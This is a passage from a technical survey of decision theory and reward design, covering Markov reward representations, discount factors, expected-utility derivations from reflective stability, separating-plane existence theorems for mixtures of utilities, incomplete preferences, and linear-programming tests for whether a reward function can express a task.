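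Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there is a Markov reward r with u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The reward is unique up to scale. Because the ranking covers all histories and doesn't depend on a particular environment, the same reward works in every environment. Abel and colleagues showed that a Markov reward may not exist when a designer specifies a task as a set of acceptable policies.

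Some ordinary preferences violate the fifth axiom. Suppose that dinner and a concert are each worth 1 more than a quiet hour. After dinner, a second dinner is worth no more than a quiet hour, but a concert is still worth 1 more. The second dinner requires γ(dinner) = 0 and the concert requires γ(dinner) = 1, so no Markov reward fits these preferences. Redescription helps here too, because if the agent's observations record whether it has eaten, dinner when hungry and dinner when full are different steps and can have different rewards.

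Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, carries out such a redescription systematically. He groups histories that end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences about how to continue, and treats each group as a new state. Preferences then depend only on the current state, but an environment with finitely many states may turn into one with uncountably many.

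Pitis asked whether rational agents must discount the future at a fixed rate, as most of reinforcement learning assumes. In his main example, an agent walks along the side of a cliff forever and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that switch paths, and none of the assignments looks irrational. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four mixed routes give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. He shows that every other fixed discount factor below 1 also fails.

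Pitis adds three axioms to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The agent must be indifferent between policies that lead to the same stochastic process, rank policies for later steps the same way just before and just after it acts, and be mildly impatient. From these seven axioms he derives a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. Unlike the γ of Bowling and colleagues, it can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. For example, it could exceed 1 when the agent learns to read, if reading makes the difference between a good and a bad library matter more.

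The right plan can still be optimal under a fixed discount factor. Pitis proves that a unique "optimizing" model with a fixed discount factor gives the optimal policy its true utility. In the formula for all the rewards that rationalise a policy, this corresponds to setting V to the true utilities and each penalty to the true loss from departing from the plan. The model may give other policies the wrong values, which matters if the agent follows one of them.

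Pitis's theorem assumes a preference ranking over pairs of a starting state and a policy. The ranking compares pairs even when their starting states differ, whereas a real agent can choose only among policies from the state it is in. Pitis therefore imagines a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", and suggests that a designer who can set the agent's internal state faces a similar choice. An observer could not learn the preferences across starting states by watching the agent act.

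### An agent that chooses its successor

The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* starts from behaviour, without assuming preferences. It notes that nothing physically stops an agent from choosing in cycles, and that the usual money-pump argument against cycles assumes the agent wants to keep its money. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond, 1988) is an older attempt to derive expected utility from consequentialism, using decision trees that combine choices and chance events.

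In the post, a *scenario* is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available action. The set of outcomes is finite, and every scenario has the same number of actions. The first of two axioms, *consequentialism*, requires only that this list determine the probability that the agent chooses each action. An agent that always takes the first action on the list satisfies it, and so does one that picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12.

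The other axiom, *reflective stability*, concerns a leader who must appoint a successor. The successor will face one of several scenarios, whose probabilities do not depend on the appointment. An applicant is a *double* if he would bring about the same lottery over outcomes as the leader would in each of these scenarios. Whenever a double applies, the leader's decision must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing a double. Since each applicant amounts to a lottery over outcomes, the appointment is itself a scenario, and consequentialism applies to it.

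Research on artificial agents already used the term "reflectively stable". Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* applies it to an agent that would build only successors that think as it does in some respect. A satisficer, which accepts any option with a good enough expected utility, is not stable in this sense because it might also approve of building a maximiser. The forum post's axiom concerns only the results that a successor brings about.

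The proof starts by showing how the two axioms can conflict. Take a leader who always picks the first action. In scenario 1 the first action gives tea and the second coffee, in scenario 2 the order is reversed, and in scenario 3 both actions give tea. Consider two appointments, each with two equally likely scenarios:

| Scenarios | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Tea in 1, coffee in 2 (the double) | Tea in both |
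| 1 and 3 | Coffee in 1, tea in 3 | Tea in both (the double) |

Both times the leader faces the same list, with an even chance of tea or coffee first and tea for certain second. Consequentialism therefore requires the same choice both times, but Stability requires the first applicant when the scenarios are 1 and 2 and the second applicant when they are 1 and 3. So no leader who picks tea in scenario 1 and coffee in scenario 2 can satisfy both axioms.

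This leader turned down a move from tea to coffee in one scenario and the opposite move in another. The post proves that a stable agent never turns down two opposite moves. Each lottery can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes, and each alternative the agent turned down gives an arrow from the agent's choice to that alternative. The set of arrows from all scenarios contains every weighted average of any two of its arrows, and it never contains both an arrow and its reverse. By a standard theorem of geometry, a plane through the origin then separates the arrows from their reverses. The direction perpendicular to this plane, pointing away from the arrows, has one coordinate for each outcome. These coordinates are the utilities, and no alternative has a higher expected utility than the agent's choice.

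If an arrow lies in the plane itself, the alternative ties with the choice. The post repeats the argument within the plane to find a second utility function that breaks such ties, and continues until none remain. With four outcomes, this takes up to three functions. The resulting agent is never indifferent between two different lotteries, so with three or more outcomes it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which requires an exact break-even point.

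The theorem rules out constant utility functions but doesn't single out any of the others. The post also proves the converse, that every agent that maximises expected utility and breaks ties in this way is reflectively stable. For example, a leader who prefers tea and a leader who prefers coffee both appoint their doubles. For a given agent the direction is unique, but only the agent's choices determine it, and those choices need not match any function a designer had in mind.

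Stability is also a stronger condition than it may appear, because it covers every possible appointment, including those no real agent will ever make. The author admits that people choose their successors no more often than they meet money pumps. The author hopes that a similar result applies to thinking, since adopting a plan resembles choosing which agent to be a moment later, but does not prove one.

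One reader of the post objected to the consequentialism axiom, using the example of a person who wants to climb a mountain for the sake of climbing it. The axiom is false of that person if outcomes exclude the action, and trivially true if they include it. The author replied that including the action breaks the theorem, because the proof needs scenarios in which any action can lead to any outcome, and climbing a mountain can't lead to not having climbed it. The mother's fair toss created the same difficulty. The author prefers to count only something like signals to the muscles as actions and to treat the climb as a consequence. That works for the climber, but not for the reader's other example, a dancer who simply likes to move her legs.

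## Existence by separating planes: undominated plans, mixtures and given sets of utilities

The theorem about leaders and successors used a plane to derive a utility function from an agent's own choices. The same geometry is more useful when the candidate utility functions are already fixed. The plane then supplies only the weights for mixing them. If agents may randomise, any plan that isn't wasteful is therefore optimal for some mixture of the given functions.

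One option *dominates* another if every utility function in the candidate set rates the first at least as high as the second, and at least one rates it higher. An option is wasteful if some available option dominates it, and *undominated* otherwise.

### From an undominated plan to a mixture

In the restaurant example, we can plot the utility of one person, Maya, on the horizontal axis and that of the other, Tom, on the vertical axis. A is then the point (10, 0), B is (0, 10) and the compromise C is (c, c). A fair coin toss between A and B gives expected utilities of (5, 5), and biased coins give the other points on the line from A to B. If C is (4, 4), the fair toss dominates it. If C is (6, 6), nothing dominates it, because the two utilities add up to 12 at C but only 10 at A, B and every toss between them.

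The proof that an undominated plan is optimal for some mixture has five steps. Let x be the plan's point on the graph.

1. Randomising makes the set of attainable points *convex*, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
2. The points that are better than x for both Maya and Tom fill the region above and to the right of x. This region is also convex, and it contains no attainable point, because such a point would dominate x.
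3. By a standard theorem, a straight line separates any two convex sets that do not overlap. Here the line must pass through x, because x is attainable and is also the corner of the better region.
4. Along the line, w₁ × (Maya's utility) + w₂ × (Tom's utility) is constant. Choose the signs so that this sum is higher in the better region. Then neither w₁ nor w₂ can be negative. If w₁ were negative, moving far enough to the right would lower the sum without limit and so cross the line, although moving right never leaves the better region.
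5. Since w₁ and w₂ are not both zero, we can divide them by their total to get weights that sum to one. No attainable point lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum than x, which means that x is optimal for this mixture.

The condition in step 5 is needed because every plan would be optimal if both weights were zero. The attainable set has a corner at (6, 6), so many separating lines pass through that point, with weights on Maya's utility from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the direct calculation. The steps are the same with more utility functions, but the line becomes a plane for three and its higher-dimensional equivalent for more than three.

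### Wald and Harsanyi

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a result of this kind in the 1940s, the complete class theorem. His options were statistical procedures, and the possible states of the world took the place of Maya and Tom. A procedure's score for a state is its average performance if that state is the true one. In the simplest case, with finitely many states, every undominated procedure is optimal for some weights on the states. Non-negative weights that sum to one are a probability distribution, so a statistician who chooses an undominated procedure acts as if she had given each state a probability before seeing any data. The theorem doesn't determine which probabilities she should use.

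In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived weighted sums from different assumptions. His aggregation theorem assumes that each individual and society as a whole rank lotteries according to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that society weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever every individual does. Society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant. Because Harsanyi starts with a social ranking of all lotteries, the same weights apply to every decision problem. The separating-line argument doesn't assume a social ranking, but it gives weights for only one problem.

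### The fungibility theorem

The forum post *A fungibility theorem*, by the user Nisan, applies the separation argument to one person with several conflicting values, such as her own welfare, her family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. Nisan credits Stuart Armstrong with posting the theorem earlier. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is of little use to someone who violates its axioms, because maximising any utility function will sometimes require choices she doesn't want to make. But if her policy for the rest of her life maximises no weighted mixture of her values, then some other policy gives her more of at least one value and no less of any other. Nisan takes this as a reason to pick a suitable mixture and maximise it. The ratio of two weights then determines how much of one value she should trade for another, for instance how much money an hour of her time is worth.

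Another forum user, Wei Dai, objected that the weights may change with the decision problem, so a rule can choose an undominated option every time without always maximising the same mixture. Dai had in mind rules such as John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

Suppose Maya and Tom follow Nash's rule and would each get 0 without an agreement. On ordinary evenings only A and B are open. On special evenings B has a guest chef, which raises Tom's utility for it to 20 and leaves Maya's at 0. Under the rule, they toss a fair coin on both kinds of evening, for expected utilities of (5, 5) on ordinary evenings and (5, 10) on special ones. Both tosses are undominated. But a toss is optimal only if A and B have equal value under the mixture. That requires a weight on Maya's utility of 1/2 on ordinary evenings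 and 2/3 on special ones, so no single mixture makes both tosses optimal.

Nisan replied that someone who can commit in advance faces only one decision, the choice of a policy for all the problems she may meet. If the two kinds of evening are equally likely, tossing a fair coin every time gives Maya 5 and Tom 7.5 on average. They would both do better, with averages of 5.5 and 9, if they agreed to go to A on every ordinary evening and, on special evenings, to B with probability 0.9 and to A otherwise. So although Nash's rule is undominated on each evening, it is dominated as a policy. Any undominated policy maximises one mixture, with the same weights on every evening.

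This answers the objection for a person with settled beliefs about the future. But as Dai pointed out, different beliefs can still give different weights. Suppose Maya and Tom apply Nash's rule once, to whole policies. If one evening in ten is special, the policy they choose requires equal weights. If nine in ten are special, it requires a weight of 2/3 on Maya's utility. Nisan added a note to the post conceding that a policy that seems today to dominate the person's current one may not have seemed to yesterday. The note also conceded that it is unclear whether to use past or present beliefs.

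Dai also doubted that the weights would be useful. If the only way to find acceptable weights is to see which options are attainable and pick one, the decision comes first and the weights merely describe it. Nisan agreed that the theorem does not help people work out their values. They also agreed that an agent whose policy happens to maximise some function need not calculate expected utilities.

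The theorem requires the expected value of each given function to matter to the agent whatever happens to the others, which is easy to overlook. One reader imagined a person who values food and water and survives for roughly as many days as she has rations of the scarcer one. She can have 1,000 rations of food, 1,000 of water, or 100 of each. A fair coin toss between the first two gives an average of 500 of each, which dominates 100 of each, but she would die within about a day of the toss instead of living for 100 days. Food and water cannot be treated as separate values here because neither is worth anything without the other. The theorem also requires that coin tosses not matter in themselves, which excludes the mother who wants to be fair to both her children. Nisan accepted this and proposed treating the agent and its coin as outside the world that the values describe.

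### Ties, end points and plans without coins

If the agent cannot randomise, the proof fails at its first step, because three separate points do not form a convex set. Suppose C is at (4, 4). C is undominated, because A is worse for Tom and B is worse for Maya. Yet no mixture makes C optimal, because no line through C has both A and B on one side and the region better for both Tom and Maya on the other. A designer who allows only deterministic plans may therefore find that no mixture of the given utilities makes a sensible compromise optimal.

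The converse of the theorem can also fail. If we add a restaurant D that scores (10, 3), Maya likes it as much as A and Tom likes it better, so D dominates A. But both score 10 under a mixture with all its weight on Maya's utility, so A is still optimal for that mixture. This can happen only when some weight is zero, because a dominating option always has the higher weighted sum when both weights are positive.

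Requiring strictly positive weights would exclude some undominated plans. Suppose Maya and Tom divide a sum of money, and each person's utility is ten times the square root of their share. Giving everything to Maya scores (10, 0) and is undominated, because she does worse under every other division. But any positive weight on Tom's utility makes it better to give him something. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, moving one per cent of the money to Tom raises the weighted sum from 9 to about 9.05. A smaller positive weight on Tom reduces the best amount to give him but never brings it to zero, because his utility rises so steeply at the start. On the graph, the possible divisions form a quarter circle whose tangent at (10, 0) is vertical, so the separating line there gives Tom no weight.

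This problem cannot arise with finitely many options and the tosses between them. The attainable set then has flat sides and finitely many corners, and each undominated point has a strictly positive mixture that supports it. A 1953 theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell shows that on a curved frontier, strictly positive mixtures still support points as close as we like to any undominated point. This only partly solves the problem, because a limit of undominated points may be dominated.

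Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that economists who study consumers can often ignore the danger of ties. If the consumers' utility functions are strictly curved, so is the frontier. In the division of money, putting all the weight on Maya selects a single point, which is undominated. But expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities in a lottery, so choices between lotteries tend to produce flat edges, like the one between A and D, where ties occur.

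### Preferences described by a set of utilities

A single person can be torn in the way that Maya and Tom disagree. Her preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) credits the game theorist Robert Aumann with the first systematic treatment of expected utility for such people. Aumann found the completeness axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". A person with incomplete preferences may have no best option in a *menu*, the set of options available to her, but she can still avoid choosing an option when she strictly prefers another. An option is *maximal* in a menu if she strictly prefers no other option in the menu to it.

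Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that drops this axiom. He looked for a single utility function that gives the better lottery a higher expected utility wherever the person has a strict preference, and equal expected utilities wherever she is indifferent. Maximising such a function always selects a maximal option. Aumann's 1964 correction withdrew one of the paper's theorems and restored it under stronger assumptions, for example that finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

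A single utility function cannot show where the person is undecided. If she is torn between Maya's tastes and Tom's, an equal mixture of their utilities agrees with all her strict preferences, but it gives A and B the same value although she leaves them unranked. With C at (6, 6), maximising the mixture selects only C, even though A and B are also maximal.

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a set U of utility functions to describe a person's preferences completely. Under such a description, she weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every function in U. She strictly prefers p if at least one function also rates it higher, so strict preference is the same as dominance. Their theorem assumes a well-behaved space of outcomes and does not extend to every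 other space. Leonetti (2025) answered a question they had left open about lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes by showing that the analogous characterisation holds when the set of all outcomes is countable and fails when it is uncountable.

Evren uses a stricter rule. The person strictly prefers p to q exactly when every function in U gives p a higher expected utility, and she is indifferent exactly when every function rates them equally. The two rules differ only when some function in U is indifferent and the others agree. With Maya's and Tom's utilities as U, here is how other options compare with one that scores (5, 5):

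| Score | Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok | Evren |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | Strictly preferred | Strictly preferred |
| (6, 5) | Strictly preferred | Unranked |
| (6, 4) | Unranked | Unranked |
| (5, 5) | Indifferent | Indifferent |

Evren compares a person who follows the 2004 rule to a coalition that acts whenever some members gain and none objects. A person who follows Evren's rule is more like someone with several selves, any one of which might make a given choice. He acknowledges that his rule has an unattractive consequence, since this person may choose A over D although D is better for one self and no worse for the other. He considers this reasonable if the theorem is meant for calculating choices, not for giving advice.

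Evren's stricter rule also makes choices more stable. Suppose one option scores (5, 3) and its only rival scores (4.9, 6). Neither dominates the other, and this remains true if the rival improves to (4.99, 6) or (4.999, 6). At (5, 6) the rival dominates, so the first option stops being maximal under the 2004 rule. It remains maximal under Evren's rule because the rival still scores no higher on Maya's utility.

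### When every maximal option is optimal for a member

Evren wants to find maximal options by ordinary maximisation, taking each utility function in U in turn and collecting the lotteries that are optimal for it. He proves that this gives exactly the maximal lotteries in any convex menu, provided that U is compact and convex and that each function in U preserves every strict preference. A menu is convex if it includes all the randomisations between its lotteries. With finitely many outcomes, U is *compact* if its utilities stay within fixed bounds and it includes the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

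If a lottery is optimal for some u in U, it is maximal, because u would give a higher score to anything in the menu that the person strictly preferred. For the converse, take a maximal lottery q* and, for each lottery q in the menu, subtract the score of q* from the score of q under every function in U. These differences are the coordinates of a point in the earlier graph, with the origin moved to q*. No such point is positive in every coordinate, since otherwise the person would strictly prefer q to q*. A separating plane then gives weights on the functions in U under which no lottery in the menu scores higher than q*. Because U is convex and compact, the mixture defined by these weights is also in U.

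So for such a set, the mixture claim and the membership claim are the same. Evren also shows what goes wrong when his conditions don't hold.

Suppose first that some member u assigns lotteries p and q the same utility, although the person strictly prefers p. Let the menu consist of p, q and all the randomisations between them. Only p is maximal, since shifting probability from q to p is always an improvement, but every lottery in the menu is optimal for u. Maximising u may therefore select a lottery that the person would never choose. Restaurants A and D are an example under the 2004 rule, with Maya's utility as u.

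His counterexample for compactness takes every number from 0 to 1 as an outcome. U contains all continuous functions that have the value 0 at outcome 0, the value 1 at outcome 1, and values between −2 and 2 elsewhere. These functions disagree about many comparisons, but they all rate outcome 1 above any lottery with a more than 50% chance of outcome 0, because such a lottery has an expected utility below 2 × 0.5 = 1.

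Take the lottery that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1, and let the menu contain all lotteries. The even lottery is maximal. Any other lottery gives some set of outcomes away from the two ends less probability than the even lottery does. U contains a function that is 2 on that set and 1 almost everywhere else, falling to 0 close to outcome 0, and the even lottery has the higher expected utility under this function. But no function in U makes the even lottery optimal. A lottery is optimal among all lotteries only if every outcome it spreads its probability over is a best outcome. For the even lottery, that would require a constant function, and every function in U is 0 at outcome 0 and 1 at outcome 1. U is convex, and under Evren's rule each function in it preserves every strict preference, so the existence result fails because U is not compact. The functions in U can become steeper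 and steeper, and their limits may have jumps and so lie outside U.

The division of money between Maya and Tom shows how the conditions on U can conflict. Under the 2004 rule, we can describe the person's preferences by all the mixtures that give both utilities a positive weight. Each of these keeps every strict preference, but the set is not compact, because the weights can approach 1 and 0 without reaching them. The plan that gives Maya everything is then maximal without being optimal for any member. Adding the two mixtures that put all the weight on one utility makes the set compact, but then A can tie with D. Evren proves that no choice of U avoids this conflict, because under the 2004 rule a compact set whose members all keep every strict preference can describe only preferences that are complete or contain no strict preferences. Gorno's *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (2017)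 strengthens the 2004 theorem so that all the functions keep strict preferences, but by Evren's result these sets cannot generally be compact.

The menu must be convex too. In Evren's example, Klaus, an academic, has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both but less well. His utilities are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the specialists and (ε, ε) for the third, where ε is less than a half. The third restaurant is maximal among the three but, like the compromise at (4, 4), is not optimal for any mixture, because a fair coin toss between the specialists scores higher, at (0.5, 0.5).

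### Maximality and E-admissibility

An option is *E-admissible* if it is optimal for at least one member of the given set, which is the same condition as in the membership claim. I. J. Good and Isaac Levi developed the concept in research on uncertain probabilities, where the utilities are known and the set contains probability distributions. Nau (2006) remarks in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that switching between the two settings merely reverses the roles of probabilities and utilities, and separating planes work in both.

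Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares E-admissibility with maximality in an example about a bent coin. The chance of heads is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70, and the agent must choose one of six bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Chances of heads for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 to 3/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 2/5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/5 to 2/3 |
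| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | None |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 3/4 to 1 |

Bets 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible. Bet 6 is optimal for some probabilities, but none between 0.28 and 0.70. It therefore satisfies the unrestricted claim, which is all that Wald's theorem guarantees, but not the claim restricted to the given set.

Bet 5 is maximal but not E-admissible. A bet is maximal unless a single rival has a higher expected value at every chance of heads in the range. Bet 2 beats bet 5 when the chance of heads is below about 0.41, and bet 3 beats it when the chance is above 0.35. At least one of them is better at every chance in the range, so bet 5 is never optimal. But neither is better throughout the range, so bet 5 is maximal. Bets 4 and 6 are not even maximal, because throughout the range bet 5 beats bet 4 and bet 1 beats bet 6.

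Troffaes uses randomisation to argue that bet 5 should perhaps not count as optimal. Choosing bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected value of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than bet 5's 2.35. No randomisation can beat an E-admissible option in this way, because an option that does at least as well as each rival under one probability distribution also does at least as well as any average of them under that distribution.

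The argument is weaker for an agent that cannot randomise. Bet 5 guarantees 2.35, the highest worst-case expected value of the six bets, so a cautious agent would pick it. That isn't an obvious mistake, even though no probability in the range makes bet 5 optimal.

The two criteria coincide when there are only two options, because an option that is beaten under every probability must then be beaten by the same rival each time. They also coincide when the set of bets is convex, as it is if the agent may randomise, and the given set of probabilities is convex and compact, as it is here. For menus without randomisation, Evren gives an exact test, building on an idea by Yuval Heller. Given a compact, convex U whose members preserve every strict preference, an option is E-admissible exactly when it would still be maximal if all the randomisations were added to the menu. Klaus's third restaurant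 and bet 5 both fail this test.

### Hand-picked lists of utilities

Convexity of the candidate set is the condition that most often fails in practice. A designer representing what people might care about will probably write down a short list of utility functions. Any list of two or more functions that differ by more than a constant, and are not rescaled versions of each other, omits the mixtures between them, so it is not convex. The separating plane still yields a mixture, but that mixture may not be on the list. For example, the compromise at (6, 6) is a maximal option that neither Maya's utility nor Tom's makes optimal.

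Adding the equal mixture to the list makes C optimal under one of the listed functions, but other undominated options can still be optimal under none of them. Suppose another restaurant scores (8.5, 3). It is optimal among A, B, C and itself when the weight on Maya's utility is between about 0.55 and 0.67, and no randomisation among the other three dominates it. But A is best under Maya's utility, B is best under Tom's, and C is best under the equal mixture, where it scores 6 and the new restaurant scores 5.75. If we know the menu beforehand, and it consists of a few options and their randomisations, we can add a suitable mixture for each undominated option, but then we are choosing the candidate set to fit the plans we meant to test with it.

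When the frontier is curved, no finite list of utilities is enough. In the division of money, each weight makes exactly one division optimal, so any finite list misses infinitely many divisions. For example, a list with Maya's utility, Tom's utility and the equal mixture covers only the two extreme divisions and the equal split.

Whether it is reasonable to add all the mixtures depends on what the list represents. If it contains several things that one agent cares about, a mixture naturally describes a compromise between them. For Klaus, the two functions are rival guesses about one guest's tastes, and the weights in a mixture are the probabilities he gives them. If the mixed restaurant scored 0.6 instead of ε, it would be a good booking for a host who thinks both guesses equally likely, but it would still not be the guest's favourite under either guess. A booking can therefore be optimal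 for a mixture without being optimal for either of the tastes she might have.

When probabilities and utilities are both uncertain, each candidate is a pair consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. Averaging the candidates' expected utilities can then produce a utility function that depends on the state, even if no candidate's does. Suppose two advisers disagree about tomorrow's weather and about the value of a concert ticket, on a scale where the worst prize is 0 and the best is 1. One thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and values the ticket at 0.2. The other thinks the chance is 0.2 and values the ticket at 0.8. Neither thinks the ticket's value depends on the weather. Averaging their expected utilities gives a chance of rain of 0.5, and a ticket received in the rain contributes (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.16. Dividing by 0.5 gives the ticket a value of 0.32 if it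 rains, and the same calculation gives 0.68 if it stays dry.

Nau notes that, for this reason, sets of such pairs are typically not convex and may even consist of separate pieces, which makes separating planes hard to apply to them. He works instead with a larger, convex set of functions whose utilities may vary with the state of the world. Without completeness, a standard set of axioms guarantees only that this larger set contains at least one proper pair. With a stronger axiom, the pairs in the set are enough to describe the preferences. But the function that a separating plane gives for a particular plan may still not be a proper pair, just as the average of the two advisers is not.

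## Counterexamples and computational tests for reward functions in sequential decisions

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the candidate set usually contains every Markov reward, so any single policy is optimal for at least one candidate, its action-matching reward. But a designer may find several policies equally acceptable and want to exclude all the others. Abel and colleagues prove that sometimes no Markov reward separates the acceptable policies from the rest.

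### Two acceptable policies out of four

Suppose a timer moves a cleaning robot back and forth between a hall and a kitchen. In each room the robot can sweep or mop, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The owner wants one room swept and the other mopped, and doesn't care which. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each room, so there are four such policies, and two are acceptable.

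Abel and colleagues compare policies by their value from a fixed starting state. Their main standard for a realisable task requires the acceptable policies to be the only optimal deterministic ones. A looser standard allows acceptable policies to differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

The robot starts in the hall, and the discount factor is 0.5. It is in the hall at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the reward for its action there has a total weight of 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3, and the reward for its action in the kitchen has a total weight of 2/3. S₁ and M₁ are the rewards for sweeping and mopping the hall, and S₂ and M₂ are the same rewards for the kitchen.

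| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep hall, mop kitchen | Yes | (4/3)S₁ + (2/3)M₂ |
| Mop hall, sweep kitchen | Yes | (4/3)M₁ + (2/3)S₂ |
| Sweep both | No | (4/3)S₁ + (2/3)S₂ |
| Mop both | No | (4/3)M₁ + (2/3)M₂ |

The first two values and the last two have the same sum, (4/3)(S₁ + M₁) + (2/3)(S₂ + M₂). If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no Markov reward meets even the looser standard.

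If the owner objects only to mopping both rooms, a reward can meet the looser standard but not the main one. A reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping meets the looser standard because it gives the three acceptable policies values of 2, 4/3 and 2/3, and the unacceptable one 0. The main standard requires the three acceptable policies to have equal values. But the values of "sweep both" and "mop both" always add up to the same total as those of the two mixed policies, so "mop both" must then have the same value too.

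### Which sets can be optimal

Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transitions would not make a suitable reward function possible for the sweep-or-mop task. When actions affect where the robot goes, the two totals may differ, so this claim needs another argument. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal and both visit each room. An optimal policy takes a best action in every state it visits, so sweeping and mopping are both best actions in the hall and in the kitchen. Any combination of best actions is optimal, including sweeping both rooms.

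The same reasoning identifies every possible optimal set, if a policy counts as optimal only when it is optimal from every starting state. Any reward determines a list of best actions for each state, and a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it chooses from the list in every state. Conversely, for any choice of non-empty lists, the optimal deterministic policies under the action-matching reward are exactly those that choose from the lists. So a set of deterministic policies can be the optimal set exactly when it contains every policy whose action in each state is one that some member of the set takes there.

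Few sets pass. With two states and two actions, 9 of the 15 non-empty sets do. With four states and three actions, there are 2,401 sets that pass out of about 2.4 × 10²⁴. (These figures count sets of policies. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, asks instead what most reward functions make optimal, a question that matters for arguments about capable agents.)

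Some sets that fail are easy to describe. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies are "always left", "always up", "always right" and "always down". If all four were optimal, a policy that goes up from one square and right from the next would be optimal too.

### States that the agent never reaches

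The other counterexample has a simpler cause. It uses the same house, where button H leads to the hall and button K to the kitchen, and the robot starts in the hall. The only acceptable policy is "always press H". A robot that follows it never leaves the hall, so "press H in the hall and K in the kitchen" has the same value under every reward. No reward can therefore make "always press H" strictly better than all other policies.

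This is consistent with the result that any deterministic policy can be the only optimal one, since that result allows ties between policies that differ only in unreached states. The ties disappear if a policy must be optimal from the kitchen as well as from the hall, or if such policies count as the same.

Neither change helps with sweeping and mopping, where the robot visits both rooms. For each acceptable policy, a reward for matching its actions makes it uniquely optimal. A constant reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, but it also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal, and no reward makes only the acceptable two optimal.

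### Some environments or all of them

By the 2021 theorem, there is at least one environment and one task for which no Markov reward works. The theorem covers three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories (finite sequences of states and actions). The sweeping and mopping example proves it for all three. With trajectories of two steps, for instance, "sweep then mop" and "mop then sweep" cannot both earn more than "sweep then sweep" and "mop then mop".

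The result does not hold in every finite environment, although Abel and Ho informally restated it that way in 2026. In an environment with only one state, a policy is just a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others realises any set of acceptable policies.

The restatement becomes true if the environment offers a choice of actions in at least two states. Suppose the only acceptable policies are two that differ in exactly two such states, and both are optimal. If both policies visit both states, a policy that copies one of them in the first state and the other in the second is also optimal. If one of them never visits one of the two states, changing its action there gives another policy with the same value. Either way, an unacceptable policy is also optimal. Abel and colleagues had suggested only that such examples "likely exist" whenever there is more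 than one state and more than one action.

### A test by linear programming

For a given environment and set of policies, Abel and colleagues' procedure finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. It relies on a policy's value being a linear function of the rewards. Each state and action has a discounted count, which is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits given less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. In the table for the cleaning robot, the counts are 4/3 and 2/3.

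The procedure has three steps:

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value, and every policy in the fringe to have a value lower by at least ε.
3. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

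Maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints is called *linear programming*, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

Comparing the acceptable policies with the fringe is enough, even though there may be vastly more unacceptable policies elsewhere. The proof relies on being able to turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If the constraints hold, such a path from an acceptable policy to an optimal one can't leave the acceptable set, because its first step outside would land on the fringe, where values are lower. So some acceptable policy is optimal. A path from any unacceptable policy to that optimal policy must enter the acceptable set from the fringe. Since value never falls along the path, the unacceptable policy is worth no more than some fringe policy, and so less than the acceptable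 ones.

Applying the procedure to the cleaning robot reproduces the counterexample. Both unacceptable policies are in the fringe. If the two acceptable policies are each worth v, the two unacceptable ones are each worth at most v − ε, so together they are worth at most 2v − 2ε. But the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same total value, so 2v is at most 2v − 2ε, which means ε cannot be positive.

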